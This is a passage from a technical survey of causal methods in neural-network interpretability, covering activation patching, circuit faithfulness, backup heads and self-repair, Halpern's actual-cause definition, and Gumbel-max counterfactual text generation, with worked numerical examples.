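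Donor values reduce this risk but don't remove it. *MIB* (Mueller, Geiger and colleagues, 2025), a benchmark for comparing interpretability methods, uses them partly because each component then takes only values it would really have. But values that are each realistic can still form an unrealistic combination. *Addressing Divergent Representations from Causal Interventions on Neural Networks* (Grant, Han and colleagues, 2025) proves this with a simple example. Suppose a network's natural activations fill a disc of radius 1. Copying the first coordinate of (1, 0) into (0, 1) gives (1, 1), which lies outside the disc. Enough patches can produce a point outside any shape except a box aligned with the axes.

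They then measured how far three common interventions move activations in real models. One adds the difference between two groups' average activations. Another replaces an activation with a sparse autoencoder's reconstruction of it. The third, distributed alignment search, learns directions in activation space along which swapping values changes the output in a predicted way. They measured both the straight-line distance between each activation and its altered version and the earth mover's distance, which is the least total movement needed to turn one cloud of points into another. All three methods produced activations that differed from the natural ones by more than the natural baseline.

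This does not invalidate the methods, because some divergence is harmless. If the next layer multiplies an activation h by a weight matrix W, and Wv = 0, then adding v to h doesn't change the result, since W(h + v) = Wh. Divergence is also harmless if later layers respond only to whether a number is positive and the patch doesn't change its sign. But whether divergence is harmless depends on the claim, since a change that doesn't affect a layer's output could still mislead someone studying the individual multiplications inside the layer.

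Divergence is harmful when it turns on a pathway that is inactive on natural inputs. Grant and colleagues construct a three-unit network that assigns an input to class A if the sum of the units is positive. Each class has two natural activations. To turn class B activations into class A activations, the intervention adds the difference between the class averages.

| Activation | Unit 1 | Unit 2 | Unit 3 | Total |
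|---|---|---|---|---|
| Class A, first | 0.25 | 0 | 0 | 0.25 |
| Class A, second | 0 | 0.5 | 0 | 0.5 |
| Class B, either | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Class B, first, after the intervention | 0 | 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Class B, second, after the intervention | 0.25 | 0 | 0 | 0.25 |

The intervention succeeds in both cases, but in the first it works entirely through unit 3, which no natural activation switches on. A researcher who looked only at the output would conclude that the direction works the same way in both.

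An unnatural activation can also have effects that appear only in some contexts. In an extended version of this network, the same patch produces class A in some contexts, as intended. In others it produces class C, which the unpatched network would never output there. No finite set of tests can rule out such effects, so Grant and colleagues recommend reporting how far an intervention moves the activations and testing it in varied contexts.

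Their proposed remedy changes how distributed alignment search learns its directions. It averages natural activations that represent the combination of values a patch should produce, and training penalises the patched activation for being far from that average. In a 7-billion-parameter language model, a small penalty reduced the divergence without making the patches less accurate. In a synthetic task with ten classes, a version of the penalty reduced the earth mover's distance from 0.032 to 0.007, and the learned directions transferred better to classes not used in training. But the penalty does not distinguish harmless from harmful divergence, and an activation close to the natural ones can still switch on a hidden pathway.

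### Changing the input instead

Bleher's coherent counterfactual ablations avoid impossible states. To switch off a group of neurons, Bleher adjusts the input in small steps, each time choosing the smallest change that lowers the group's active neurons at equal rates. Once they are all at zero, a statistical test identifies which other neurons changed by more than a set margin, and each of these has a "link" from the group.

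Bleher tried this on networks with seven or eight internal neurons that sort points on a plane into four quadrants. One hand-built network has separate neurons for detecting x > 0, x < 0, y > 0 and y < 0, followed by one neuron for each quadrant. As intended, the earliest links to appear connected the neuron for the top-right quadrant to the detectors for x > 0 and y > 0.

However, these links ran in both directions. The quadrant neuron comes after the detectors, so overwriting it could not affect them. It is linked to them only because the method switches it off by moving the input, which also changes the detectors. So a link shows that neurons change together as the input moves, not that one affects the other. In this network, only 40% of the links between pairs ran from a neuron to one it feeds directly.

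The largest structure from a trained network had 365 parts, counting neurons, links between pairs and links from larger groups, while the largest from a hand-built network had 23. Networks with random weights, which classified no better than chance, had structures similar in size to those from trained networks. For one architecture, five of the twelve structures from untrained networks were larger than the trained network's structure for the same quadrant. Bleher concludes that the size of such a structure is not evidence that the network learned it.

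### Patching along a single direction

Makelov, Lange and Nanda's example of a patch that works through an unused route is easiest to see in their smallest network, which copies its input to its output:

- h<sub>1</sub> = x
- h<sub>2</sub> = 0
- h<sub>3</sub> = x
- y = 2h<sub>2</sub> + h<sub>3</sub>

Here h<sub>1</sub> varies but doesn't affect the output, so it is *disconnected*. Changing h<sub>2</sub> would affect the output, but h<sub>2</sub> never varies, so it is *dormant*. Only h<sub>3</sub> both varies and affects the output.

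Suppose the input is 1 and the donor input is 5. In coordinates (h<sub>1</sub>, h<sub>2</sub>), the original run is at (1, 0) and the donor run is at (5, 0). Patching along the diagonal moves the original point to (3, 2), where h<sub>1</sub> + h<sub>2</sub> equals the donor's total of 5. Now h<sub>2</sub> is 2 and h<sub>3</sub> is still 1, so the output is 2 × 2 + 1 = 5, the same as for the donor input. But copying both h<sub>1</sub> and h<sub>2</sub> in full from the donor run leaves the output at 1.

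Large models have many disconnected dimensions that patches like this can use. Each MLP in GPT-2 small computes 3,072 numbers and compresses them to 768, so at least three quarters of the dimensions before compression are disconnected. Makelov and colleagues used distributed alignment search to look for a direction that represents the order of the two names in the sentence about Mary and John. They searched the MLP in layer 8, which earlier work had found to contribute little to this task, and the running vector that each layer revises, as it stands just after layer 8. The table shows how much each patch reduced the model's preference for the right name, in log-odds, and how often it flipped the answer. A reduction of more than 100% means the model preferred the wrong name on average.

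| What the patch replaces | MLP: reduction | MLP: answers flipped | Running vector: reduction | Running vector: answers flipped |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The learned direction | 46.7% | 4.2% | 140.7% | 74.8% |
| The same direction without its disconnected part | 13.5% | 0.2% | 127.5% | 63.1% |
| The whole activation | −8% | 0.0% | 123.6% | 54.8% |

In the MLP, the patch loses most of its effect when the disconnected part is removed, and replacing the whole activation makes the model slightly more confident in the right answer. In the running vector, the disconnected part is whatever the main name-copying heads cannot read, and all three patches have similar effects.

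Wu, Geiger and colleagues, several of whom had developed distributed alignment search, reject the word "illusion" in *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments* (2024). They argue that natural activations will almost always vary in some directions that later layers ignore, and that a patch that exploits this reveals a fact about the network's geometry.

Wu and colleagues also argue that the test for illusions rejects good directions. In the copying network, patching h<sub>3</sub> from 1 to 5 gives the right output, 5. When they remove the disconnected part of that direction and patch along the rest, they get only 1.8. The output drops because they do not rescale the shortened direction to length 1, which the standard definition of a patch requires. With rescaling, the output is 5. The suspect diagonal also gives 5 after the same treatment, so they are still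 right that the test cannot separate good directions from bad ones in this network. Makelov and colleagues themselves call the distinction artificial here, because rotating the axes swaps the two directions' roles.

The GPT-2 evidence doesn't depend on the small network. Wu and colleagues count a patch that flips 4.2% of answers as a failure to find anything. They object to measuring log-odds because a patch can halve them without changing the answer, for example by moving the probability of the right name from 0.505 to 0.5025. Makelov and colleagues had already argued that several components often contribute to the same task, so a component matters if patching it removes nearly half the model's preference, even if that patch rarely flips the answer by itself.

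Both groups agree that this MLP normally contributes little to the task. They disagree about whether the patch's partial effect reveals a real structure or misleads the researcher. The best evidence that it misleads comes from a control like Bleher's, in which Makelov and colleagues replaced the MLP's weights with random numbers. They could still find a direction, and its effect was even stronger, so such an effect is poor evidence of anything the MLP learned.

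### Finding a fact and editing it

A finding from early 2023 had already raised doubts about what patching locates. Researchers had used causal tracing, the method in the Space Needle example, to find where a model stores a fact. The method adds noise to the subject's name, restores the clean activations at one layer and measures how much the output recovers. The designers of ROME, which edits a fact by changing the weights of one MLP, had used such results to choose which layer to edit.

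Hase and colleagues tested whether tracing predicts where editing works, using 652 facts known to the language model GPT-J. At layer 6, which ROME usually edits, the correlation between a fact's tracing result and the success of the edit was −0.13, and at most other layers it was near zero. The choice of layer alone explained 94.7% of the variation in success, and adding the tracing result raised this to 94.8%.

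The comparison probably makes the choice of layer look more informative than it is. Edits achieved more than 96% of the possible change on average at every layer except the last, so much of that 94.7% may reflect one bad layer. But the high success rate is surprising, because it means edits work even in layers where tracing finds little sign of the fact. Hase and colleagues also designed an editing task to match tracing as closely as possible. In that task, tracing predicted success to some extent, but always editing an early-to-middle layer still worked better than using tracing to choose the layer.

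Later that year, Makelov and colleagues offered an explanation by showing that a ROME edit is roughly equivalent to an intervention along one direction in the MLP. Such an intervention can work through a dormant pathway whether or not the layer stores the fact. When they removed the disconnected part of that direction, less than 0.1% of the possible change remained. So a successful edit shows that a layer can override a fact, but it does not confirm that the layer stored it.

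### What a faithfulness score averages over

A circuit's *faithfulness* score measures how closely it reproduces the full model's behaviour, usually after the researcher ablates everything else. In 2024, Miller and colleagues retested circuits from three earlier studies and found that seemingly minor changes to the ablation had large effects on the scores. One was Wang and colleagues' GPT-2 circuit, which had been described as a set of connections but tested by replacing the outputs of whole attention heads. Replacing a head's output affects every later component that receives it, while changing a connection affects only one. Miller and colleagues concluded that a score reflects the researcher's method as well as the circuit, since the ablation partly determines the task the circuit has to perform.

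The *MIB* benchmark (Mueller et al., 2025) responded by fixing the donor prompts and scoring circuits at ten sizes, from 0.1% of the model's connections to all of them. It also uses separate measures for two goals that researchers had both called "faithfulness", finding the parts that help the model perform well and describing what the model does. For example, a circuit might score 120% of the full model's performance because it leaves out the heads that push against the right answer. That would be a good result for the first goal but a 20-point error for the second.

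Testing methods against a shared standard makes them comparable but doesn't show that the chosen ablation is the right one. One search method found circuits for the GPT-2 task with an average error of 0.03 when it used donor values, 0.28 when it used averages and 0.29 when it used constants chosen to do the least harm. Random circuits had an error of 0.75. But the benchmark also used donor values to test the circuits, so their advantage was to be expected, as Mueller and colleagues acknowledge.

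Asiaee's *Certified Interventional Fidelity* defines every score as an average over a stated distribution of inputs and a stated distribution Π of interventions, so changing either distribution changes the quantity being estimated.

An ordinary confidence interval is too narrow if researchers check their results as they go and stop when the numbers look good, so the framework also provides intervals that remain valid however often they check. In the more efficient version, a hypothetical gambler bets against each candidate value for the average. If a candidate is correct, the gambler has at most a 5% chance of ever multiplying the stake by 20, so the method discards any candidate for which the gambler does so. Researchers may also concentrate on interventions that seem likely to fail, as long as they weight the results to match Π. If a type of intervention makes up 10% of Π but 20% of the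 tests, each of those tests counts half.

Asiaee tested the framework on a network that recognises handwritten digits from the MNIST dataset, comparing it with reduced versions that kept 256 of the 512 units in one layer. Each test gave some of these units the values they have on another image, made the matching change in the reduced network and checked whether the two networks still predicted the same digit. The table shows how often they agreed at each probability of swapping a unit.

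| How the reduced network was made | 10% chance of a swap | 50% chance of a swap |
|---|---|---|
| Keep the units that vary most | 99.0% | 68.9% |
| Merge units using fitted formulas | 98.4% | 55.9% |
| Keep units at random | 95.4% | 52.1% |

The framework certifies that all three agree with the original at least 90% of the time with mild swaps, but it certifies none of them with severe swaps. The choice of output measure also matters more with severe swaps. In a separate comparison, agreement on the predicted digit gave a score of 0.674, while a measure based on the full set of probabilities gave 0.578, and their intervals did not overlap.

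On the GPT-2 task, Asiaee took the activations of circuits of 3 to 13 attention heads on clean prompts and restored them in runs on corrupted prompts. Average recovery was between 0.959 and 0.972, with a margin of about 0.005 after 2,000 tests. Certifying a recovery of at least 0.95 took 357 tests for the 13-head circuit and 840 for the 3-head circuit. So a researcher can be nearly certain of a circuit's score and still not know which of these circuits is the better explanation. Asiaee says the framework solves estimation but not identification.

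### From the patched run to the normal one

Once a researcher has stated these choices, a patching result supports a claim such as "On prompts like these, restoring these three heads recovers about 96% of the model's preference for the right name, on average." This causal claim about the model is true even if the patch creates a state that no prompt would. To claim that the model normally uses these heads to complete the sentence, the researcher also needs evidence about unpatched runs.

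Makelov and colleagues provide such evidence for the direction they found in GPT-2's running vector. On ordinary prompts, activations along this direction clearly separate the two orders of names. The heads that Wang and colleagues had identified as the source of this information write to the direction. The direction is also close to the one that most strongly shifts the attention of the main name-copying heads from one name to the other, with a cosine similarity of 0.78 (identical directions score 1 and random ones about 0.03). Together with the patching results, this is good evidence that the model normally uses the direction. But Makelov and colleagues knew which heads to check only because Wang and colleagues had already mapped the circuit by hand.

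## Outputs with several sufficient causes

A patch can change a model's output through a route that the model does not normally use. Ablation can lead to the opposite error, because removing a component that produces the output in the normal run may change nothing if another component is enough to produce the same output. So although a change in the output shows that the ablated component made a difference, the lack of a change does not rule it out as a cause.

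### Counterfactual dependence

The idea that an effect would not have happened without its cause goes back to David Hume, and the philosopher David Lewis gave it its modern form in 1973. *Missed Causes and Ambiguous Effects* (Mueller, 2024) sets out Lewis's account. An event E *depends* on an event C if E would have happened had C happened, and would not have happened had C not happened. C causes E if a chain of these dependences leads from C to E, even if E does not depend on C itself.

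Most causal methods in interpretability test for dependence. Mueller argues that this predictably leads researchers to miss redundant causes and to assume wrongly that if A affects B and B affects the output, then A affects the output.

The standard counterexample to that assumption is a boulder that rolls towards a hiker, who ducks and lives. The ducking depended on the boulder and the survival depended on the ducking, but the hiker would also have lived if the boulder had never moved. Similarly, a circuit search that keeps only components with an effect on the output can leave out the earlier steps that produce those components' values. Mueller's example is a circuit that continues numbered lists in Pythia-70M, a small language model. The circuit included a layer-3 feature for "next item in a sequence", with nothing feeding into it. Mueller then searched for what affected that feature and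 found earlier features for single numbers, lists of numbers and increasing sequences.

### Two networks with the same ablation results

Two small networks illustrate redundant causes. Both have the output y = max(h<sub>1</sub>, h<sub>2</sub>), and removing a component means setting it to 0. In the *duplicate network*, h<sub>1</sub> and h<sub>2</sub> are both 1. In the *backup network*, h<sub>1</sub> is 1 and h<sub>2</sub> = 1 − h<sub>1</sub>, so h<sub>2</sub> is normally 0 and becomes 1 only if we remove h<sub>1</sub>.

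| Run | Duplicate network: h<sub>1</sub>, h<sub>2</sub> | y | Backup network: h<sub>1</sub>, h<sub>2</sub> | y |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Normal | 1, 1 | 1 | 1, 0 | 1 |
| Remove h<sub>1</sub> | 0, 1 | 1 | 0, 1 | 1 |
| Remove h<sub>2</sub> | 1, 0 | 1 | 1, 0 | 1 |
| Remove both | 0, 0 | 0 | 0, 0 | 0 |

Philosophers call the duplicate network a case of *overdetermination*, because two causes act at once and each would have been enough on its own. The backup network is a case of *preemption*, because h<sub>1</sub> produces the output and also keeps h<sub>2</sub> from producing it.

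In the backup network's normal run, h<sub>1</sub> is the only active component, yet ablation suggests that it does nothing. The ablation correctly shows that removing h<sub>1</sub> alone would not stop a harmful behaviour, but it misleads someone who wants to know what produced the output.

Mueller writes that simple ablations would reveal the preempting cause and miss only the backup. That is true if the backup is weaker than the component it replaces. But if the backup can replace that component completely, ablating either one alone leaves the output unchanged, so simple ablations miss both.

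Lewis's chains can help with the backup network. Suppose h<sub>1</sub> reaches the output through a later step z = h<sub>1</sub>, so that y = max(z, h<sub>2</sub>). Removing z leaves h<sub>1</sub> at 1 and h<sub>2</sub> at 0, so y falls to 0. The output depends on z and z depends on h<sub>1</sub>, so h<sub>1</sub> is a cause under Lewis's rule. But the rule also makes the boulder a cause of the hiker's survival, and it does not help with the duplicate network.

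Overdetermination can also be a matter of degree. Suppose the right answer starts with log-odds of 0 and two components each add 4. The model gives that answer a 99.97% probability with both components, 98.2% with one and 50% with neither. A researcher who removes one component at a time and ignores small effects would discard both if they measured probability, but keep both if they measured log-odds.

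The evidence for backups is much stronger than the evidence for simultaneous overdetermination, which Mueller acknowledges nobody had yet demonstrated in a large language model. The effects of components that promote the same answer usually add up, so removing any one of them has a measurable effect.

### Necessity and sufficiency

A component is *necessary* for the output on one input if removing it and letting the rest of the network run changes the output. It is *sufficient* if restoring it in a run that lacked the output brings the output back. Over a set of inputs, researchers can report the share on which the component passes each test, or the average size of the effect.

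Removing a component from a clean run therefore tests necessity, and restoring it in a corrupted run tests sufficiency. *Rethinking Circuit Completeness in Language Models* (2025) divides connections into three kinds of logical gate, which give different results:

| How two components combine | Remove one from the clean run | Restore one in the corrupted run |
|---|---|---|
| OR, as in max(h<sub>1</sub>, h<sub>2</sub>) | No change | Output returns |
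| AND, as in h<sub>1</sub> × h<sub>2</sub> | Output lost | No change |
| Adder, as in h<sub>1</sub> + h<sub>2</sub> | Partly lost | Partly returns |

Removal cannot find all the inputs to an OR gate, and restoration has the same limitation with AND gates. The paper also proves that the smallest circuit with the best faithfulness needs only one connection from each OR gate, so a search for small, faithful circuits will tend to leave out duplicates.

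Mueller recommends both removing components where they are active and injecting them where they are not. This finds both components in the duplicate network. It fails in the backup network, because a corrupted run with h<sub>1</sub> at 0 has h<sub>2</sub> at 1 and already produces the output, so there is nothing to restore.

Researchers can test whether a circuit is sufficient by ablating everything else, and whether it is necessary by ablating only the circuit. *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026) measured how necessary circuits were by how far accuracy fell without them. With zero ablation, circuits from one search method averaged 0.56 across six tasks, and circuits from another averaged 0.11. A low score could mean that backup components compensated for the missing circuit, or that the search picked unimportant components.

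### Backups in language models

The best-known backups are the heads in GPT-2 small that took over when Wang and colleagues knocked out the main name-copying heads. *Conditional Co-Ablation* (2026) repeats this kind of experiment but turns the main heads down gradually.

| Share of the main heads' output removed | Preference for the right name | Size of the backup heads' output | Further loss from removing a backup head |
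|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 2.583 | 1.000 | 0.047 |
| 50% | 2.441 | 1.077 | 0.076 |
| 100% | 2.357 | 1.150 | 0.104 |

The output of the backup heads grew by 15%, compared with 0.6% for randomly chosen heads. The backup heads also contribute a little in the intact model, and their importance rises gradually.

In *The Hydra Effect*, McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023) found similar behaviour in a 7-billion-parameter Chinchilla model from DeepMind. They gave it 1,209 factual prompts and replaced one attention layer's output with its output on other prompts. They measured how much each later layer directly added to the top answer's logit (its score before conversion to a probability). A later attention layer often added more than before, and some late MLPs that normally lower the top answer's logit lowered it less. For ablations in the middle layers, these two changes together restored about 70%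 of the lost logit. Wang and colleagues had suspected that backups came from dropout, a training technique that switches off random parts of a network, but DeepMind had trained this model without it.

Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, extended the test to single attention heads, ordinary text and several families of models. They measured:

self-repair = change in the logit − change in the head's direct effect

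If a head directly adds 0.5 to the correct token's logit, and removing it lowers the logit by only 0.2, self-repair is 0.5 − 0.2 = 0.3. Self-repair was common in later layers but incomplete on average. It also varied greatly between tokens, and on some tokens the model did better without the head.

Perhaps 30% of this self-repair came from the normalization step before the logits are computed, in which the model divides its final activation by a number proportional to the activation's size. Removing a head usually makes the activation smaller, so the model divides by a smaller number and amplifies everything that remains. Suppose the head contributed 0.5 to a logit of 10, and removing it amplifies the rest by 2%. The new logit is 9.5 × 1.02 = 9.69, a drop of 0.31 instead of 0.5, even though no other component has changed its output.

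Some searches find no backup. *Where Animacy Lives in Large Language Models* (2026) removed circuits for the concept of animacy from four models and then looked for compact replacement circuits, which scored near zero. But the search started from results for the intact model and seems to have used them to rank the remaining connections. A backup that is idle in the intact model would rank low. The paper also acknowledges that redundancy could be spread over many more connections.

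### Idle backups and counterweights

An ablation that has a surprisingly small effect does not show whether another component stepped in or had been working against the removed one all along. Suppose h<sub>1</sub> is normally 1, and compare two outputs:

- Idle backup: y = h<sub>1</sub> + 0.7(1 − h<sub>1</sub>), which falls from 1 to 0.7 without h<sub>1</sub>.
- Counterweight: y = h<sub>1</sub> − 0.7h<sub>1</sub>, which falls from 0.3 to 0 without h<sub>1</sub>.

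In both cases h<sub>1</sub> directly contributes 1, but removing it lowers the output by only 0.3. The two cases differ in the normal run, where the idle backup contributes 0 and the counterweight contributes −0.7.

*Every Ablation Is a Dose* (Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu, 2026) argues that self-repair comes from counterweights. Four open models of 7 to 9 billion parameters, from the Llama, Gemma, Qwen and Mistral families, judged statements true or false. In each model, one or two neurons accounted for slightly more than half of the total effect on the verdict. Ahmad and colleagues varied the values of these core neurons using a "dose" λ. The neurons have their normal values at λ = 1, their values for the opposite statement at λ = −1, and values halfway between at λ = 0.

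For each of 81 later neurons and directions, they fitted a line to its contribution to the right verdict:

contribution = own + γλ

The slope γ was reliably different from zero for 68 of them and negative for 52. The fitted line for one Gemma neuron is −0.195 − 0.653λ. This neuron normally contributes −0.85, which counts against the right verdict. Its contribution shrinks to about −0.20 when the core neurons are set to the midpoint and becomes +0.46 when they take their opposite values. Lines fitted at three doses also predicted contributions at doses in between, explaining 65% to 91% of the variation, depending on the model.

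The response is therefore gradual, as it was for the backup heads in GPT-2. Ahmad and colleagues call any component with a negative slope a counterweight, but some of these components do not normally oppose the right verdict. Two in Mistral contribute about +0.2 in the intact model and more as the core signal weakens, so they are closer to partly active backups.

*LLM Layers Immediately Correct Each Other* (Patrawala, Feng and colleagues, 2026) provides further evidence that components oppose each other in normal runs. In five of seven families of open models, each layer tended to reverse part of what the previous layer had added. The cosine similarity between neighbouring layers' contributions averaged about −0.2, where −1 would mean exactly opposite directions. When the researchers changed the strength of one layer's contribution, the next layer adjusted its correction. This pattern was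 absent in GPT-2, so it cannot explain that model's backup heads.

These measurements come from open or older models, not current frontier systems. Ablation understates how much the removed component contributed, whether the other component is a backup or a counterweight.

### A definition of actual cause

McGrath and colleagues ask which component is responsible for an output, the one that produced it in the intact network or the ones that compensate after an ablation. They suggest looking to research on *actual causality*, which concerns the causes of one particular event. Halpern (2015), in *A Modification of the Halpern-Pearl Definition of Causality*, gives a definition with three conditions. A set of variables X having the values x is an actual cause of an outcome if:

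1. X really had the values x, and the outcome really happened.
2. For some set of other variables W, the outcome would not have happened if X had taken some other values while W stayed at its actual values.
3. No smaller part of X meets the first two conditions.

If removing a component changes the output, the second condition holds with W empty, so an ordinary ablation still identifies a cause. The definition also allows freezing other components at their values from the normal run.

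In the backup network, h<sub>2</sub> was 0 in the original run. Holding it at 0 and setting h<sub>1</sub> to 0 gives max(0, 0) = 0, so h<sub>1</sub> is a cause. Changing h<sub>2</sub> makes no difference while h<sub>1</sub> is 1, so h<sub>2</sub> is not a cause. Pearl's natural direct effect uses the same calculation for h<sub>1</sub>, since it holds the mediator at the value it had before the intervention.

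In the duplicate network, freezing h<sub>2</sub> at its actual value of 1 keeps the output at 1 even when the other component is changed to 0. Neither component is a cause by itself. Changing both to 0 changes the output, so each is part of a joint cause. Under the earlier Halpern-Pearl definitions, a researcher can set h<sub>2</sub> to 0 even though its actual value is 1, so each component counts as a separate cause.

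The modified definition also correctly implies that the boulder did not cause the hiker's survival, because without the boulder the hiker lives whether or not they duck.

Another of Halpern's examples resembles the way components add to a logit. Company A dumps 100 kg of pollutant into a river, company B dumps 60 kg, and the fish die.

| Amount needed to kill the fish | Actual cause |
|---|---|
| 120 kg | A and B, each separately |
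| 80 kg | A only |
| 50 kg | A and B jointly |

Likewise, an attention head could add the same amount to the right answer's score on three prompts but have a different causal status on each, depending on how much was needed for the model to choose that answer.

### What the definition requires

The second condition depends on what the network would do under combinations of changes, so removing one component at a time is not enough to test it. Suppose a modified version of the backup network always output y = 1, whatever h<sub>1</sub> and h<sub>2</sub> were. On the same input, its activations would match the original's, and removing either component alone would still leave y at 1, but neither component would be a cause. To tell the two networks apart, a researcher needs the equation for y or a run with both components set to 0, and can get either from the weights.

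What counts as a cause also depends on which variables the description includes. Let m be 1 when h<sub>2</sub> is 1 and h<sub>1</sub> is 0, and rewrite the duplicate network's output as y = max(h<sub>1</sub>, m). The output is the same as before for every combination of h<sub>1</sub> and h<sub>2</sub>. But m is 0 in the normal run, and if we hold it at 0, removing h<sub>1</sub> changes the output. Now h<sub>1</sub> is a cause by itself, and h<sub>2</sub> is not part of any cause. Halpern defends this kind of result, arguing that adding a variable for the mechanism shows that we care how the outcome came about. For a neural network, describing the computation in terms of attention heads may therefore give different causes than describing it in terms of neurons.

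Freezing can also overstate a component's causal role. Suppose y = 1 + h<sub>1</sub> + h<sub>2</sub>, where h<sub>1</sub> is 1 and h<sub>2</sub> = −h<sub>1</sub> erases what h<sub>1</sub> adds. The output is 1 with or without h<sub>1</sub>. But if h<sub>2</sub> is frozen at −1, removing h<sub>1</sub> lowers the output to 0, so under the definition h<sub>1</sub> is a cause of the output being 1. Patrawala and colleagues found partial erasure of this kind in most of the model families they studied, so the problem is probably common.

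Halpern discusses a similar case, in which an assassin poisons a drink only because a bodyguard has already added the antidote. By the definition, the antidote caused the victim's survival. He suggests excluding abnormal situations, such as one where the assassin adds the poison even though there is no antidote. For a network, researchers could exclude states that no input produces. But then the definition would no longer give the correct verdict on the backup network, where h<sub>1</sub> and h<sub>2</sub> are never both 0. Researchers also have to limit the replacement values, since a large enough value of almost any activation would change the output.

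### The cost of finding actual causes

Halpern proves that deciding whether a single variable is an actual cause is NP-complete, so no known method is fast in every case. Each variable can be changed, frozen or left to follow its equation, which gives up to 3<sup>n</sup> combinations for n variables.

*Computing Actual Causes for Neural Network Predictions under Structured Causal Inputs* (Strobel, Azeem and Leue, 2026) presents an algorithm that finds every minimal actual cause of a network's prediction. The variables are true-or-false input features, such as whether a loan applicant has high expenses, and the algorithm assumes a known causal model of how these features affect each other. It calculates the range of outputs possible for a group of feature combinations and discards the group if none of them could change the prediction.

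It finished every test with up to 28 variables, or about 2.3 × 10<sup>13</sup> combinations, within the 180-second limit per test. The median time at 28 variables was 34.5 seconds. A third of the tests ran out of time at 30 variables, and all did at 34. Trying every combination worked only up to 20 variables. With 10 variables, increasing the network from 96 to 8,160 hidden units hardly affected the running time.

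In this experiment, 68.7% of the completed tests had more than one minimal cause. Strobel and colleagues also studied a network that flags households receiving US food assistance to be checked for benefit errors. When they ignored the causal links between inputs, the median number of causes rose from 23 to 50, and 14.9% of the causes found were spurious according to their causal model.

They did not apply the method to a network's internal activations. Wang and colleagues' circuit has 26 heads, which is within the range of 28 variables, but each head outputs a vector rather than a true-or-false value. All 144 heads in GPT-2 small would give about 5 × 10<sup>68</sup> combinations. Freezing all other components, as McGrath and colleagues do to measure direct effects, avoids the search but misses causes that work through them. A researcher who already suspects a particular backup can check it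 with one extra run that removes the main component while freezing the backup at its normal value.

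## Counterfactuals when the output is sampled at random

Researchers can answer counterfactual questions by rerunning a network because the same input and activations always give the same result. This is true of the probabilities a language model computes, but usually not of its text, because most systems draw each token at random. Suppose a model says its favourite colour is blue, and we want to know whether it would still have said "blue" if the prompt had been slightly different. Even someone who knows every weight must first decide whether the altered run gets the same random draw as the original or a new one.

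Chatzi, Corvelo Benz and colleagues (2024), in *Counterfactual Token Generation in Large Language Models*, illustrate the difference with a reply in which a model names blue and adds that it is the colour of the sea. They replace "blue" with "purple" and let the model continue. With new random numbers, the model writes a thank-you to the user for asking. With the original random numbers, it writes that purple is the colour of lavender. The first continuation is an interventional result, a sample of what the model tends to write after "purple". The second is a counterfactual result, which shows how this particular reply would have continued if the model had written "purple".

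The sampler, the part of the program that picks the token, is one more structural equation. Its inputs are the model's probabilities and some random numbers, which are exogenous variables. The weights determine the probabilities but not the sampler, and many different samplers produce tokens at the same rates. So interventional facts don't determine counterfactual ones when the output is sampled, although they do for a fixed prompt without sampling.

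### The Gumbel-max method

Chatzi and colleagues proposed one particular sampler for this purpose, and so, independently, did Ravfogel, Svete and colleagues (2024), in *Gumbel Counterfactual Generation From Language Models*. For every token v in the vocabulary, the program adds a random number g<sub>v</sub> to the log of the token's probability p<sub>v</sub>. It then picks the token with the highest score:

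score of v = log p<sub>v</sub> + g<sub>v</sub>

Each g<sub>v</sub> is an independent draw from the Gumbel distribution, which a program can compute as −log(−log u), where u is a random number between 0 and 1. With this noise, each token is chosen with probability exactly p<sub>v</sub>, so the output has the same distribution as in ordinary sampling. All the randomness is in a list of numbers that a researcher can hold fixed while changing the prompt or the model.

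Chatzi and colleagues save the state of the random number generator at every token and use it to recreate the noise. Reusing a single seed is not enough, because the altered run starts partway through the text, so each token would get the noise originally drawn for an earlier one.

Ravfogel and colleagues instead infer the noise from the text, so their method also works when nobody saved it. For each token in the original text, they:

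1. draw a value for the winning score from its known distribution;
2. draw a score for every other token from a Gumbel distribution shifted by that token's log-probability and cut off at the winning score;
3. subtract the log-probabilities from the scores, which leaves the noise.

Researchers first infer noise values that could have produced the original text, which is the abduction step of Pearl's procedure. They then change the model and generate the text again with the inferred noise, adding fresh noise if the new text is longer. Many noise values could have produced the same text, so both steps are random, and repeating them can give a different counterfactual text.

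### A worked example

Suppose the model gives "blue" a probability of 0.5, "green" 0.3 and "red" 0.2, and the sampler picks "blue". A small change to the prompt would make the probabilities 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1, so a fresh draw would give "blue" with probability 0.6.

If the Gumbel noise stays fixed, the model is certain to output "blue" again. "Blue" had the highest score in the original run, and the change raises its score by log(0.6/0.5), or about 0.18, leaves the score of "green" unchanged and lowers that of "red" by 0.69.

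Another common sampler lays the tokens end to end on a line from 0 to 1, in a fixed order, and gives each a length equal to its probability. It then draws one random number and picks the token at that point. With the order blue, green, red, this sampler also keeps "blue". But the two samplers give different results if the original answer was a different colour. The table shows the probability that the answer would have been "blue" after the change.

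| Original answer | Probability of that answer | Gumbel-max, same noise | Fixed order, same random number | Fresh draw |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blue | 0.5 | 1 | 1 | 0.6 |
| Green | 0.3 | 0.09 | 0.33 | 0.6 |
| Red | 0.2 | 0.36 | 0 | 0.6 |
| Weighted average | – | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.6 |

Every column averages 0.6, so nobody could tell the samplers apart by counting outputs, just as no experiment on X could distinguish the two models in the two-coin example.

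Without any assumption about the sampler, the probabilities imply only that "blue" would have stayed "blue" with a probability between 0.2 and 1. After the change, "green" and "red" have a combined probability of 0.4, so at most 0.4 of the original 0.5 probability of "blue" could have switched to them. *Robust Counterfactual Inference in Markov Decision Processes* (2025) warns that such bounds are often as wide as 0 to 1, and that loose bounds compound over a series of random steps. Generating a paragraph of text involves many such steps.

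### Counterfactual stability

The property that keeps "blue" in place is *counterfactual stability*. Oberst and Sontag (2019), in *Counterfactual Off-Policy Evaluation with Gumbel-Max Structural Causal Models*, introduced it to ask whether patients who died would have lived under a different treatment policy. Suppose a change moves the probability of each outcome i from p<sub>i</sub> to p′<sub>i</sub>. If outcome i happened, stability allows outcome j to replace it only if

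p′<sub>j</sub> / p<sub>j</sub> > p′<sub>i</sub> / p<sub>i</sub>

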